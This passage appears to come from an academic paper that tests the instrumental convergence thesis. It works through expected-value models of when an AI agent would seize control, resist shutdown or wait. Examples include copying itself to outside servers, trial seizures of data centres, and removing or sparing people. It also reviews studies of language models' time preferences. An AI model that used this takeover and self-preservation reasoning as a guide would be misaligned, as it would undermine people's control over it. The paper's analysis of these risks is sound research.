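Tarsney notes that the proposed convergent goals include both gaining resources and keeping one's options open. These two goals conflict when the seizure is irreversible. The system gains resources by seizing, but it keeps its options open by waiting, because it can still seize later but can't undo a seizure.

A defender of instrumental convergence could therefore count either action as support for the thesis, by saying that a system that seizes wanted resources and one that waits wanted to keep its options open. To make a prediction, the defender has to say beforehand which goal the system will put first, and that depends on γ and k.

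Turner and colleagues prove a bound on how much POWER, the formal measure of power, can change when a move is reversible. The bound implies that if a patient system can reliably seize control in one step and hand it back in the next, it already has nearly all the POWER it would have after the seizure. We therefore can't tell whether it will seize control just from knowing that it seeks POWER.

An option is also worth only what the agent might gain by using it. If the system knew that people's cooperation was worth 2, it would have no reason to give up a seizure worth 12 to keep the option of working with them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that having more options can be a burden, because choosing among them takes more thought and others may resent an agent that has more options than they do. Someone who predicts that an agent will keep its options open needs to say which options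 it might want to use.

### What each act closes off

An OECD chapter on quasi-option value points out that both the benefits and the costs of a policy can be irreversible. Restraint therefore doesn't always keep every option open, even if it seems to with forests. An agent that holds back can suffer a permanent loss, such as the shutdown in Saklakov's model, just as Thompson's agent can permanently lose income by grabbing too much.

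Suppose that, with probability p, people shut the system down for good while it waits to learn what the seizure is worth, and that seizing removes this risk. Waiting is then worth 5γ(1 − p). At γ = 0.95, the system seizes at once if p is above about 79% when the seizure is irreversible, but above only about 5% when it can undo a bad seizure at a loss of 1. If the opportunity exists only now, waiting is worth nothing, so the system seizes in both cases.

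It also matters who can undo the seizure. In the table above, only the system could, and it did so only if the seizure went badly. People would also want to undo seizures that went well for the system. Suppose they retake control after half of those, leaving the system with 0. Even if the system loses only 1 from a bad seizure, seizing now is then worth 2 instead of 4.5, and waiting is worth 2.5γ, so the system waits at any discount factor above 0.8. Being able to undo its own mistakes easily makes the system more likely to seize now, but it is more likely to wait if people can easily undo its successes.

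A specification therefore has to list which options each choice closes off, including the choice not to act, and how hard it would be for each side to reopen them. Take the AI system that has the passwords needed to copy itself to servers outside its company. The copying might be called "reversible" because the system could delete the copies later, but the staff would still know that it had made them. If it makes no copies, it loses nothing until the staff change the passwords, but after that it may never get another chance.

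### An agent with nothing to learn

Waiting has option value only if the agent expects to learn something that could change its decision. If the system in the seizure example expects to learn nothing, an irreversible seizure will look as good at the next step as it does now, so acting now is worth 1 and waiting is worth γ. The system therefore seizes immediately whenever the discount factor γ is below 1.

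Between these extremes, the system might get a report that is only sometimes right. The table shows how this affects its choice about the irreversible seizure.

| How often the report is right | What the system does after a bad report | Value of waiting | The system waits if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | seizes | γ | never |
| 55% | seizes | γ | never |
| 60% | holds back | 1.4γ | γ is above 0.71 |
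| 80% | holds back | 3.2γ | γ is above 0.31 |
| 100% | holds back | 5γ | γ is above 0.2 |

A report that is right 55% of the time contains information, but it is worthless to the system because the system would go ahead with the seizure even after a bad report. The seizure's expected value would still be positive, at 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 8 = 0.1.

Whether the agent waits depends on what it expects to learn, so an overconfident agent is more dangerous here than one that recognizes its uncertainty. An agent that wrongly believed the seizure was certain to be worth 10 would seize at once, even if a perfect report was due at the next step.

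The system also has to be able to get the information without carrying out the seizure. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning and points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. If the system can find out what people's cooperation is worth only by losing it, it learns nothing by waiting.

The system might then start small. Suppose it can seize a tenth of the data centres, for a tenth of the gain or loss, and learn from that what the rest would be worth. The trial is worth 0.1 on average. If it goes well, the system seizes the remaining nine tenths one step later, so the whole plan is worth 0.1 + 4.5γ. At γ = 0.9 this is 4.15, compared with 1 for seizing everything now. An observer would see the system seize a little power and, half the time, stop there.

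This kind of waiting differs from waiting for better odds. The agent that was studying its operators' security already wanted to take over and needed a better chance of success. The system in the seizure example could seize successfully today, but it doesn't yet know whether it wants to. If it waits for a perfect report, there is a 50% chance that it will seize at the next step and a 50% chance that it never will.

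Someone who explains an agent's restraint by the option value of waiting should say what the agent is unsure about, when it will find out, and which answer would make it act. If the agent gets that answer and still holds back, the explanation was wrong.

### Does a takeover keep every option open?

One could object that an agent in full control hasn't closed off any options. It can still serve people, leave the forests standing, or hand back power if it changes its mind, while an agent that holds back keeps its options only as long as people let it. Thorstad sketches a similar argument on behalf of Turner and colleagues, in which an agent that wants to preserve its options might take as many resources as possible, both to have more options and to stop people from closing them off.

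An agent that removes people can no longer cooperate with them. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is as high as it can be in a state from which the agent can reach every other state in one step and stay wherever it likes. A takeover that kills people doesn't lead to such a state, because the agent can't get back to a world with those people in it. Even if the agent spares them, it may not be able to regain their trust.

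Thorstad also replies that an agent can favour acts that preserve its options without trying to make those options as secure as possible. Even an agent that did value security might not value it enough to cause a catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of an argument based only on options. Whether an actual agent would cause a catastrophe depends on how much it would lose by holding back.

The system in the seizure example has three plans. The first is the irreversible seizure, which removes people and is worth 1. The second is to seize control but spare people. If the system can later hand back control and regain their cooperation at a total loss of 1, this plan is worth 4.5. The third is to wait, which is worth 5γ. At γ = 0.8, waiting is worth 4, so the system takes over at once but spares people in case it needs them. At γ = 0.95, waiting is worth 4.75, so the system waits. Option value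 is therefore a better reason to expect an agent to keep people alive than to expect it to leave them in charge.

Even this reason to wait disappears if the agent has nothing to learn about people. If it already knows that its own machines can replace nearly everything they do, so that their cooperation is worth only 2, it gains 10 by removing them. If people would cooperate just as well under its rule, it gains 12 by taking over and sparing them.

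A takeover closes off some options, but this protects people only from an agent that doesn't yet know whether it needs them. The protection may not last long. At γ = 0.95, the system that waits learns one step later what people's cooperation is worth, and half the time it then takes over.

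## What does a full specification commit the thesis to, and what would count against it?

Anyone who knows an agent's rewards, discount factor γ, shutdown risk p, success chance q and takeover cost C can work out what it will do if it maximises expected value. For the chess machine with γ = 0.99, a 1% shutdown risk, an 80% chance of success and a cost of 1, playing on is worth 50.25 and trying to take over the switch is worth 78.2, so the machine tries. This calculation doesn't use instrumental convergence. If the machine does try, that supports expected-utility theory and the claim that the machine wants to play chess, but it is not evidence about machines that want other things.

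The thesis adds that the answer would be the same for most other goals the machine could have. To test this, we have to vary the goals and keep the situation fixed. Gallow does so in theory by specifying a decision, drawing the agent's desires at random, and asking which action those desires would favour. He says he knows a natural way to assign probabilities to desires, but not to all the decisions an agent could face.

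### One situation, several goals

Suppose five AI systems face the same operators, with the same horizon, odds and cost as the chess machine above. Each earns 1 per step, by its own measure, while it runs under human control. Their goals differ in how much a takeover would raise or lower what they earn, and in how much of their work would continue while they are off. In Saklakov's model, every agent earns the same after a takeover as before it, and nothing while it is off.

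| Goal | Earnings per step after a takeover | Earnings per step while off | Value of restraint | Value of takeover | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play chess | 1 | 0 | 50.25 | 78.20 | takes over |
| Calculate digits of pi, with twice as many computers after a takeover | 2 | 0 | 50.25 | 157.40 | takes over |
| Make paperclips in a factory that can run slowly by itself | 1 | 0.3 | 65.18 | 84.14 | takes over |
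| Map the stars, after losing a fifth of the telescopes in the struggle | 0.8 | 0 | 50.25 | 62.36 | takes over |
| Teach children, half of whose parents would withdraw them | 0.5 | 0 | 50.25 | 38.60 | holds back |

Four of the five take over. If these goals are equally common, a defender of instrumental convergence should expect 80% of agents in this situation to do the same. But if we add a sixth agent that wants whales to thrive, and they would thrive just as well with the agent switched off, restraint is worth 100 to it and takeover 98. This agent holds back, and the expected share falls to 67%. A defender therefore has to specify which goals are in the class and how common each one is before predicting a share.

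The goals in a test also need to differ in ways that could affect the result. If we replaced chess with draughts, every number in the first row would stay the same, because the model measures everything in units of one step's reward. A test with chess, draughts and Go would therefore count much the same goal three times.

Some goals don't belong in this test. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would be irrational, because it would keep the person waiting. This agent hardly cares about anything after the milk arrives, so its failure to gather them doesn't count against a prediction for agents with γ = 0.99.

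Even the cost depends partly on the goal. Gallow points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that power will have a low cost for a superintelligence is assuming something about its desires. The chess machine would lose a game or two by fighting people, but an agent that loves quiet could lose far more. A defender who sets C = 1 for every agent therefore excludes some goals.

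### What share should we expect?

Gallow tries to avoid choosing a class of goals by drawing goals completely at random. He assumes that we expect no possible world to satisfy the agent better than any other, that each world is as likely to satisfy it more than average as less, and that how much it likes one world is independent of how much it likes another. He proves that, under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either action in any one-off choice between two. So 50% of agents with goals drawn this way prefer takeover to restraint, whatever the odds and whatever happens afterwards.

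The share can be higher if a takeover gives the agent further choices. Suppose restraint leads to one outcome, while an agent in control can pick any of four others. If the agent's desires are random, each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it chooses takeover 80% of the time.

Tarsney leaves it to later work to calculate such shares when the attempt may fail, but this case is simple enough to extend. If failure leads to a sixth outcome, and the agent's utility for each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then on average the best of the four outcomes is worth 0.8 and failure is worth 0.5. If a takeover succeeds with probability q, the share of agents that attempt one is 0.8q + 0.5(1 − q), or 0.5 + 0.3q. This share is 65% when the chance of success is 50%, and 53% when it is 10%.

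On these assumptions, at least half of agents attempt a takeover however strong the opposition is, because an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer the outcome of a failed takeover to the outcome of restraint as the other way round. Saklakov's agents, by contrast, all get nothing once they are shut down. At γ = 0.99, with a 1% shutdown risk and a 10% chance of success, every one of them would hold back. Two defenders of the thesis could therefore both appeal to "most goals", agree on the horizon and the odds, and still predict opposite behaviour.

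*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow by narrowing the class of goals to those that require the agent to keep operating for some time. For these goals, early shutdown is a loss by definition, so nobody needs to show that random desires are biased towards survival. The narrower class excludes the agent that cares about whales. It still includes the teaching agent, which doesn't take over because it would lose half its pupils by doing so. Having a goal in this class therefore guarantees a motive to avoid shutdown, but that motive may not be strong enough to justify every way of avoiding it.

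The prediction also needs a definition of "most" for agents with more than two options. Gallow gives an example with three actions in which the agent's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%. If the first were takeover, it would be the most common choice, but most agents would do something else. As he points out, an option can be more likely than the others without being likely. For example, people who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but hardly anyone picks exactly 500 million.

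### Five commitments

A defender who writes down a full specification is committed to five claims about the agents:

- They nearly always choose the action with the highest expected value by the standard of their own goals.
- Their beliefs about the opposition match the stated values.
- Their goals come from the stated class, and stay the same throughout the test.
- They have no strong aversion to seizing power as such.
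- They switch between restraint and takeover near the break-even values, and in the direction that the model gives.

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly sorts the requirements for a rational takeover attempt into an agent's ability to plan in pursuit of goals, the structure of its motives, and the incentives it faces. Carlsmith also assumes that the AI judges its own chances fairly accurately. This matters because if the chess machine's real chance of success is 80% but it believes the chance is 30%, it values an attempt at 28.7 and holds back.

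The claim that agents maximise expected value also stipulates an answer to the philosophical question of what it is to "promote" a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs such an account, and examines accounts based on probability and on fit. Defenders who use the models above have chosen one based on probability. Someone with a different account could agree about every probability and still disagree about which action serves the goal better.

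We can't ensure that an agent has a goal from the stated class just by rewarding that goal in training. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes what training rewards an agent for from what the agent learns to pursue. For example, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting the keys. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. An experimenter who wrote "opens chests" in the specification would have predicted its behaviour from the wrong goal.

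A defender also can't assume that goals stay fixed. Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their utilities won't change, and Bostrom argued that most agents have a reason to preserve their goals. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a perfectly rational agent might hold back at step 50 because it no longer has the goal it had at step 1. A defender would then need separate evidence that the agent's goals are stable.

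The assumption about aversion is the easiest to abuse, because a defender who sets C afterwards can hide any aversion in it. To prevent this, the defender can write down the practical losses from a takeover in advance and set a separate limit on the agent's dislike of seizing power. In the opening example, the chess machine gains about 28 steps' reward by attempting a takeover, so the defender's prediction holds only if the machine's aversion is worth less than that. At γ = 0.999 the gain is about 707, so the prediction would hold even with a much stronger aversion.

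When a prediction fails, we know that at least one commitment is false, but not which one. A defender who blames a hidden aversion after every failure is no better off than one who says that the agent is waiting. The defender has to say beforehand how to check each commitment without relying on the choice being explained.

### Which results would count against it?

The next table applies this to agents with goals like playing chess, which earn a steady reward while running and nothing while off. Unless a row gives other values, γ is 0.99, the shutdown risk is 1% and the takeover cost is 1, which makes the break-even chance of success about 52%.

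The last two columns give the predictions of two rival accounts. One is that developers have trained the agents to be strongly averse to seizing power. The other is that the agents have no stable goals, so what they pursue changes from one occasion to the next.

| Situation | Prediction of the specified thesis | Result against the thesis | Strong trained aversion | No stable goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
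| The chance of success is 90% | most take over | most hold back | nearly all hold back | choices vary between repeated runs |
| The chance of success is 20% | most hold back | most take over | nearly all hold back | choices vary |
| The chance of success is 53% | none, as it is too close to break-even | none | nearly all hold back | choices vary |
| The chance of success rises from 20% to 90% | most switch to takeover | few switch | few switch | no steady change |
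| The chance of success is 30%, and γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999 | most switch to takeover | few switch | few switch | no steady change |
| The chance of success is 30%, and the shutdown risk rises from 1% to 5% | most switch to takeover | few switch | few switch | no steady change |
| The chance of success starts at 50%, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining chance of failure | most of those still running wait, then try around step 18 | most try by step 2, or are still holding back at step 60 | nearly all hold back throughout | attempts have no typical date |
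| A seizure that always works may prove a mistake, γ is 0.5, and undoing it becomes cheap | most switch from waiting to seizing | few switch | few switch | no steady change |

If an agent holds back when its chance of success is 20%, that doesn't help us choose between the specified thesis and a trained aversion, because we would expect it under both. Observing more such agents wouldn't help, so neither defenders of the thesis nor critics who believe in a trained aversion can count these cases as evidence for their view over the other.

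Takeover attempts by agents with a 20% chance of success would count against the thesis. The agents might overestimate their chances, or they might want power for its own sake. Neither explanation would be reassuring, because people would face more attempts than the specification led them to expect.

The rows in which one quantity changes are the most useful, because the rival accounts disagree about them. They also make it harder to rescue the thesis by assuming that agents have a moderate aversion to seizing power. Suppose most of the agents with γ = 0.99 switch to takeover at a success chance of 82% instead of 52%. A defender could explain this with an aversion worth 30 steps' reward, which is legitimate if the defender then keeps the figure at 30. For agents with γ = 0.999, the same aversion puts the break-even chance at about 12%. If most of these agents still hold back at 50%, one aversion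 can't explain both results.

Patience favours takeover in Saklakov's model and restraint in Thompson's, so a defender of the thesis also has to choose between the models before seeing what more patient agents do.

Agents could also obey expected-utility theory while instrumental convergence fails. Suppose we test 20 agents with varied goals, and each does what best serves its goal, but only six take over. These results fit expected-utility theory but contradict the claim that most goals in this class favour takeover.

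If most of the agents take over regardless of the odds, Bostrom was right that many agents pursue power, but the explanation that they choose it as a means to their goals looks wrong.

### How many restrained agents are enough?

Suppose a defender predicts that 80% of the goals in the stated class lead to takeover. If we test one agent and it holds back, the defender can fairly say they expected this from one agent in five.

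Suppose we test 20 agents whose goals we draw independently from the class. The defender should expect about 16 takeovers. If the prediction is right, the chance of 10 or fewer is about 0.003. Exactly 10 takeovers would be about 87 times as likely if the true share were 50% as if it were 80%. After a result that low, the defender would have to give up the predicted share, the class, or one of the five commitments.

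The defender needs to give a number for this to work. If "most" means only more than half, the share could be 51%. A result of 10 or fewer takeovers would then be unsurprising, with a chance of about 55%, even though it is very hard to reconcile with a share of 80%.

Both sides should also agree in advance on what will count as failure. They might agree to reject the 80% prediction if 12 or fewer of 20 agents take over. With this rule, they would wrongly reject a true prediction about 3% of the time. If the real share were 50%, they would detect the error about 87% of the time.

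These figures depend on the goals being independent. Suppose the 20 agents are four groups of five copies, and the copies in each group share one goal and always make the same choice. Then the chance that at most 10 agents take over is the chance that at most two groups do, which is about 18%.

The expected share should also allow for mistakes. If 80% of goals favour takeover but each agent chooses the worse action 10% of the time, the expected share is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The defender has to include the error rate in the specification, because if they add it later, they can choose whatever rate makes the result fit.

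### What the thesis loses by being specific

All this makes the thesis testable by restricting it to certain agents in certain situations. The argument for catastrophic risk uses something broader. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out this argument in six premises. As Thorstad summarises them, by 2070:

- People will be able to build powerful AI agents, at a price they can afford.
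- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- This will grow until humanity has lost power altogether.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

A specified thesis covers only part of this. It might imply that most agents with γ = 0.99, an 80% chance of success and little aversion to seizing power will take over, but it leaves open whether anyone will build such agents or give them such good odds. On the other hand, Carlsmith's argument requires only that some misaligned agents seek power, so it could hold even if fewer than half did so in a test. A low share would still weaken one reason for accepting that premise, unless there were another reason to expect people to build some of the power-seeking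 ones.

Thorstad thinks strong conclusions were never available without assumptions of this kind. He calls this lesson "Nothing from nothing" and takes Gallow's results to support it. In his other paper on the theorems, he objects that they assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. We want to know what agents will do given the choices designers actually make, and a result about agents designed with no judgment shows at most that designers should use some judgment.

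In his paper on shutdown, Thorstad similarly argues that strong further premises are needed to get from the usefulness of self-preservation to a catastrophic difficulty in shutting agents down, and that Bostrom's statement doesn't supply them. Gallow concludes that we need more empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

A defender can answer that the narrower class may still be the important one. Companies want agents that can carry out long projects, and people may give such agents increasing control over computers and money. If long horizons and good odds become common, a thesis about agents with both would apply widely. But the argument also requires these agents to have little aversion to seizing power, and the ability to carry out long projects doesn't imply that.

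Thorstad is right that misalignment alone doesn't supply the missing assumption. An agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but not in a way that threatens anyone. He thinks a catastrophe would require an agent that gives far too little weight to people's loss of power, or values its other goals so highly that they outweigh this loss. The two can combine in the chess machine. An aversion worth 100 steps' reward stops it at γ = 0.99, where it would gain 28, but not at γ = 0.999, where it would gain 707. An aversion that looks strong in tests with short horizons could therefore be too weak at longer ones.

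To illustrate how well language models understand such things, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives. This shows that a model can recognise an objection to a catastrophic plan, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act if it could gain real power.

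Tarsney defends a modest thesis on different grounds. He says the exact share hardly matters to someone worried about catastrophe, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power is more than enough to worry about.

This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the thesis predictive. A defender who claims only even odds should expect 10 takeovers among 20 agents, which is also what we would expect if each agent decided by tossing a coin. The 50% needs support as well. Gallow's result gives even odds for any two actions when desires are random, so the figure would be the same for an action unrelated to power, such as dancing, and reflects only our ignorance about the agent.

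Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seizing power for its own sake. He accepts that no goal would then be certain to attract every agent, since some might be arbitrarily strongly averse to pursuing it. But he finds it natural to suppose that an agent whose basic preferences are unknown is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. The thesis would then predict less, though agents might still be more likely than not to choose power.

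The chess machine's situation, where takeover is worth 28 more than restraint, shows both effects. If agents neither like nor dislike seizing power, every agent with a goal like chess takes over. If each agent's attitude to seizing power is instead equally likely to be anything from a liking worth 50 to a dislike worth 50, an agent takes over unless its dislike is worth 28 or more, so 78% of them do. This fits Tarsney's suggestion that the tendency would become weaker but could survive.

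The calculation changes if developers deliberately train agents not to seize power. They have an obvious reason to do that and little reason to do the opposite. If training moved the whole range up by 50, so that dislikes ran from 0 to 100, only 28% of agents would take over. Tarsney allows for this. He says he hasn't argued that real agents' goals will be close to random, and that their values might predictably make them disinclined to seek power. A defender who predicts that 78% of agents will take over is therefore also predicting that training won't have moved the agents' preferences that far.

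## Can the three quantities be known apart from the behaviour they are meant to explain?

A defender who sets γ = 0.99 before a test needs some basis for that number other than the agent's past restraint, because agents with very different amounts of patience can behave identically for as long as they stay under human control.

### Two agents that comply

Two agents in the shutdown-risk model each earn 1 per step. The first has γ = 0.99 and faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step. The second has γ = 0.9801 and faces no risk. Restraint is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) to the first and 1/(1 − 0.9801) to the second, which is 50.25 in both cases.

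They also discount every delayed reward equally. For each step of delay, the first agent multiplies a reward by 0.99 because it is impatient, and by 0.99 again because it may not be running by then. The product, 0.9801, is the second agent's discount factor. The two agents would therefore make the same choice whenever an observer offered them work rewarded soon or work rewarded later.

Each agent can now attempt a takeover with a 90% chance of success and C = 0, where failure means permanent shutdown. The first agent expects 0.9 × 99, or about 89, from trying, so it tries. The second expects about 44 and holds back. It would hold back even if success were certain, because it would be giving up a step's reward to remove a risk it doesn't face.

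Operators who knew each agent's shutdown risk could work out its discount factor from its choices about work. Without knowing that risk, they couldn't use their records of good behaviour to tell the two agents apart.

### What choices reveal about patience

Economists have the same problem with people and firms. They use dynamic discrete choice models, in which someone repeatedly picks from a few options and each pick affects the situations they face later. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) start from a negative result they credit to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Suppose we know how often an agent picks each option in each situation and how each option changes the situation. Suppose we also set the utility of one option to zero and assume a distribution for the random influences on the agent's choices. Then for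 every discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1, exactly one set of utilities for the other options reproduces the data.

Suppose an agent spends a step tidying its code, which lowers its payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 at the next step. It gains 0.8 overall if γ = 0.9 and it neither likes nor dislikes tidying, but also if γ = 0.1 and it likes tidying enough to add 1.6. We couldn't tell these two agents apart from any record of how often they tidy. Abbring and Daljord add that the unrestricted model has no empirical content because it can fit any choices, which is the economists' version of the complaint about the waiting reply.

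Their remedy is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that two choices bring the same immediate utility but lead to different prospects. One example is Medicare Part D, the American insurance scheme for prescription drugs. Patients paid 25% of further drug costs once their yearly spending passed $275, and the full cost between $2,510 and $5,726. A short-sighted patient cuts back only after crossing the $2,510 line, while a patient who looks ahead may cut back as it gets close. If a drug does the patient as much good just below the line as it does well below it, a difference in behaviour between those two levels must come from thinking about the future.

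Even with one such restriction, more than one discount factor may fit the data. Abbring and Daljord prove that if the agent's choices differ between the two cases, or its prospects differ in a sense they define, the factors that fit are separate values, and there are only finitely many once we exclude those very close to 1. In one of their examples, the same data fit discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95. The agent could be giving little weight to a large difference in its prospects or much weight to a small one.

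They get a single value for patience in some problems where one option ends or resets the process, such as replacing a bus engine. But even there, we can infer nothing about patience from choices if the agent gives up nothing upfront by acting. In their example, a firm that can enter and leave a market for free only needs to consider the current period's profit. Similarly, if the chess machine could disable its switch without missing a game, we could infer almost nothing about its patience from an attempt.

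Abbring and Daljord show that data can refute a model with an exclusion restriction. If defenders of instrumental convergence state such restrictions in advance, data can refute their claims too.

### When one discount factor isn't enough

Some agents may not have a single discount factor. People often show present bias, which economists model by multiplying all future rewards by the same extra factor, β. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying both factors requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

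Present bias could make an agent keep postponing an attempt to take over. If the first agent above has an extra factor of 0.5, trying now is worth 44.55 to it, trying at the next step 44.66, and never trying 25.63. It therefore decides to try at the next step, but then it faces the same choice and puts the attempt off again. If it never notices the pattern, it holds back for ever while always planning to take over one step later. A defender who called it a would-be power-seeker would describe its plans correctly but not its behaviour.

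### Goals and competence

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise all the reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal, where a policy is a rule giving the agent's action in each state. Many reward functions qualify, even when the observer knows the environment and the agent really is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes all policies equally good.

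Observing the agent in more environments can help identify its rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set aside harmless ambiguities, such as whether every reward is doubled, and show how an observer who chooses the environments well can remove the rest. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments are typically enough for agents that choose somewhat randomly in a known way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which two agents that differ only in their discount factors reveal their shared rewards, up to a constant. The last two results assume the observer already knows the discount factors. So we can learn the rewards if we know how patient the agents are, and a suitable restriction on the rewards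 can tell us about their patience, but we need one or the other to begin with.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent is rational. It splits an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into a policy. It proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the rewards are.

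Suppose the chess machine always plays on. It might want to play chess and be too impatient to go for the switch. It might want nothing and play out of habit. It might get a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does, and look no further than the current step. Or it might hate everything it does and always pick the worst action available.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the last three, silly as they seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. The silly explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account of an agent's goals and biases needs more. Reversing both the planner and the rewards in the realistic account also gives an explanation that is about as simple but has exactly the opposite goals. These conclusions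 are only semi-formal, because they depend on using a "reasonable" programming language and nobody has settled what that means.

The planner here includes false beliefs, limited planning and inconsistency over time. Behaviour alone therefore can't establish an agent's horizon or its estimate of the opposition, and watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation, about the planner or the rewards.

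I don't think this rules out a specification. All the explanations of the chess machine imply the same behaviour in the environment where we know its policy, but they imply different behaviour in new situations, such as its first real chance of a takeover. A defender of the specification can assume in advance that the machine maximises expected value and check whether the prediction holds in those situations. An engineer also knows things about a machine that an economist doesn't know about a firm, including how it was built.

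### Setting the horizon in training

The most direct approach is to choose the discount factor, γ. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, developers often choose the γ used to add up the rewards. That value determines which behaviour training favours, but the agent may learn a different one.

Suppose developers train an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, and the longest wait it faces in training is five steps, for a reward of 2 instead of 1 now. Any agent with a discount factor above about 0.87 would wait. Agents that had learned 0.88, 0.95 and 0.999 would therefore get identical scores, and training wouldn't favour any of them. But with a 1% shutdown risk and a free takeover that always works, the break-even discount factor is about 0.91, so the agent with 0.88 would hold back and the other two would take over.

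The same gap exists for goals, as with the agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Longer training tasks would narrow the range of horizons that fit, but only up to the length of those tasks, and the horizons that matter most for takeover may be longer.

### Asking language models about delayed rewards

Researchers have also tried to measure time preference by questioning the model. In *EconEvals* (2025), a language model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. Its choices yield an implied annual interest rate and a score for how reliably that rate describes them. Further trials give the model an interest rate to apply, to check that it can do the arithmetic. This check is sensible, because if a model can't apply a stated rate, its choices are weak evidence of its own.

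The answers are often too unstable to give a useful number. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of choices between sooner and later payments of up to 20 cents, and asked where in the list they would switch to the later payment. From this they calculated discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. They also told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to the largest possible change between the two instructions. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers of a small Llama model varied widely. GPT-4o's answers also varied widely, and it discounted more steeply when told to think of the future.

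Mazyaki and colleagues count responsiveness as a success because they want assistants that adapt to their users. But it could be a problem for a specification, because if one sentence in a prompt can move a model across nearly the whole scale, a defender would have to state the discount factor for each prompt. The scale is also too short at the patient end. A factor of 0.95 over four weeks makes a reward a year away worth about half as much as one today, and the test can't distinguish a model with that factor from one that hardly discounts at all.

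*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a more basic failure in most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering. A bigger premium for waiting should make a model more willing to wait, but these models' fitted choices didn't show that pattern. No discount factor describes such a model, so none can be used to predict its behaviour.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. It used a standard questionnaire to estimate a rate k, where a reward t days away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, so a reward lost half its value when it was about 77 days away. The language models had a k below 0.005, so the same loss took more than 200 days. But asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model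 less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

They also tested whether models respect a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and up to $500,000 in ten years. In the key cases the deadline was one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, still chose the larger sum about half the time, largely because of the order in which the options appeared. Among 30 models, only large commercial systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

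Rios-Sialer and colleagues then examined Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which comes closer to measuring a horizon apart from behaviour. A simple classifier used the activity in one layer to distinguish short-term from long-term content with 99.2% accuracy. Adding a signal to another layer raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold. But the same model chose the impossible payment half the time. It represented time horizons without reliably using them, so inferring a horizon from its activity wouldn't have predicted its choices.

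Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked inside only this one small model, and all the tests of patience above use choices about money. A model that picks $100 now for a user may be guessing what users want, so its choice is weak evidence of how far ahead it looks when pursuing its own goals. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier cognitive tests mostly use single prompts or short horizons, and instead tests models in a setting where they wait minute by minute.

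### Changing the risk and finding the break-even point

An experimenter can also vary the shutdown risk or the chance that a takeover succeeds, and see at what point the agent attempts one. Suppose we run many copies of an agent from the same starting state and find that, at a 1% shutdown risk, it attempts a takeover when its chance of success is at least 91%. At a 5% risk, suppose the threshold is 57%. We want to know the agent's discount factor and its cost C, which includes any aversion to seizing power.

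The two measurements do not determine the two unknowns, because they fit both a patient agent that is strongly averse to seizing power and a less patient agent that has almost no aversion to it.

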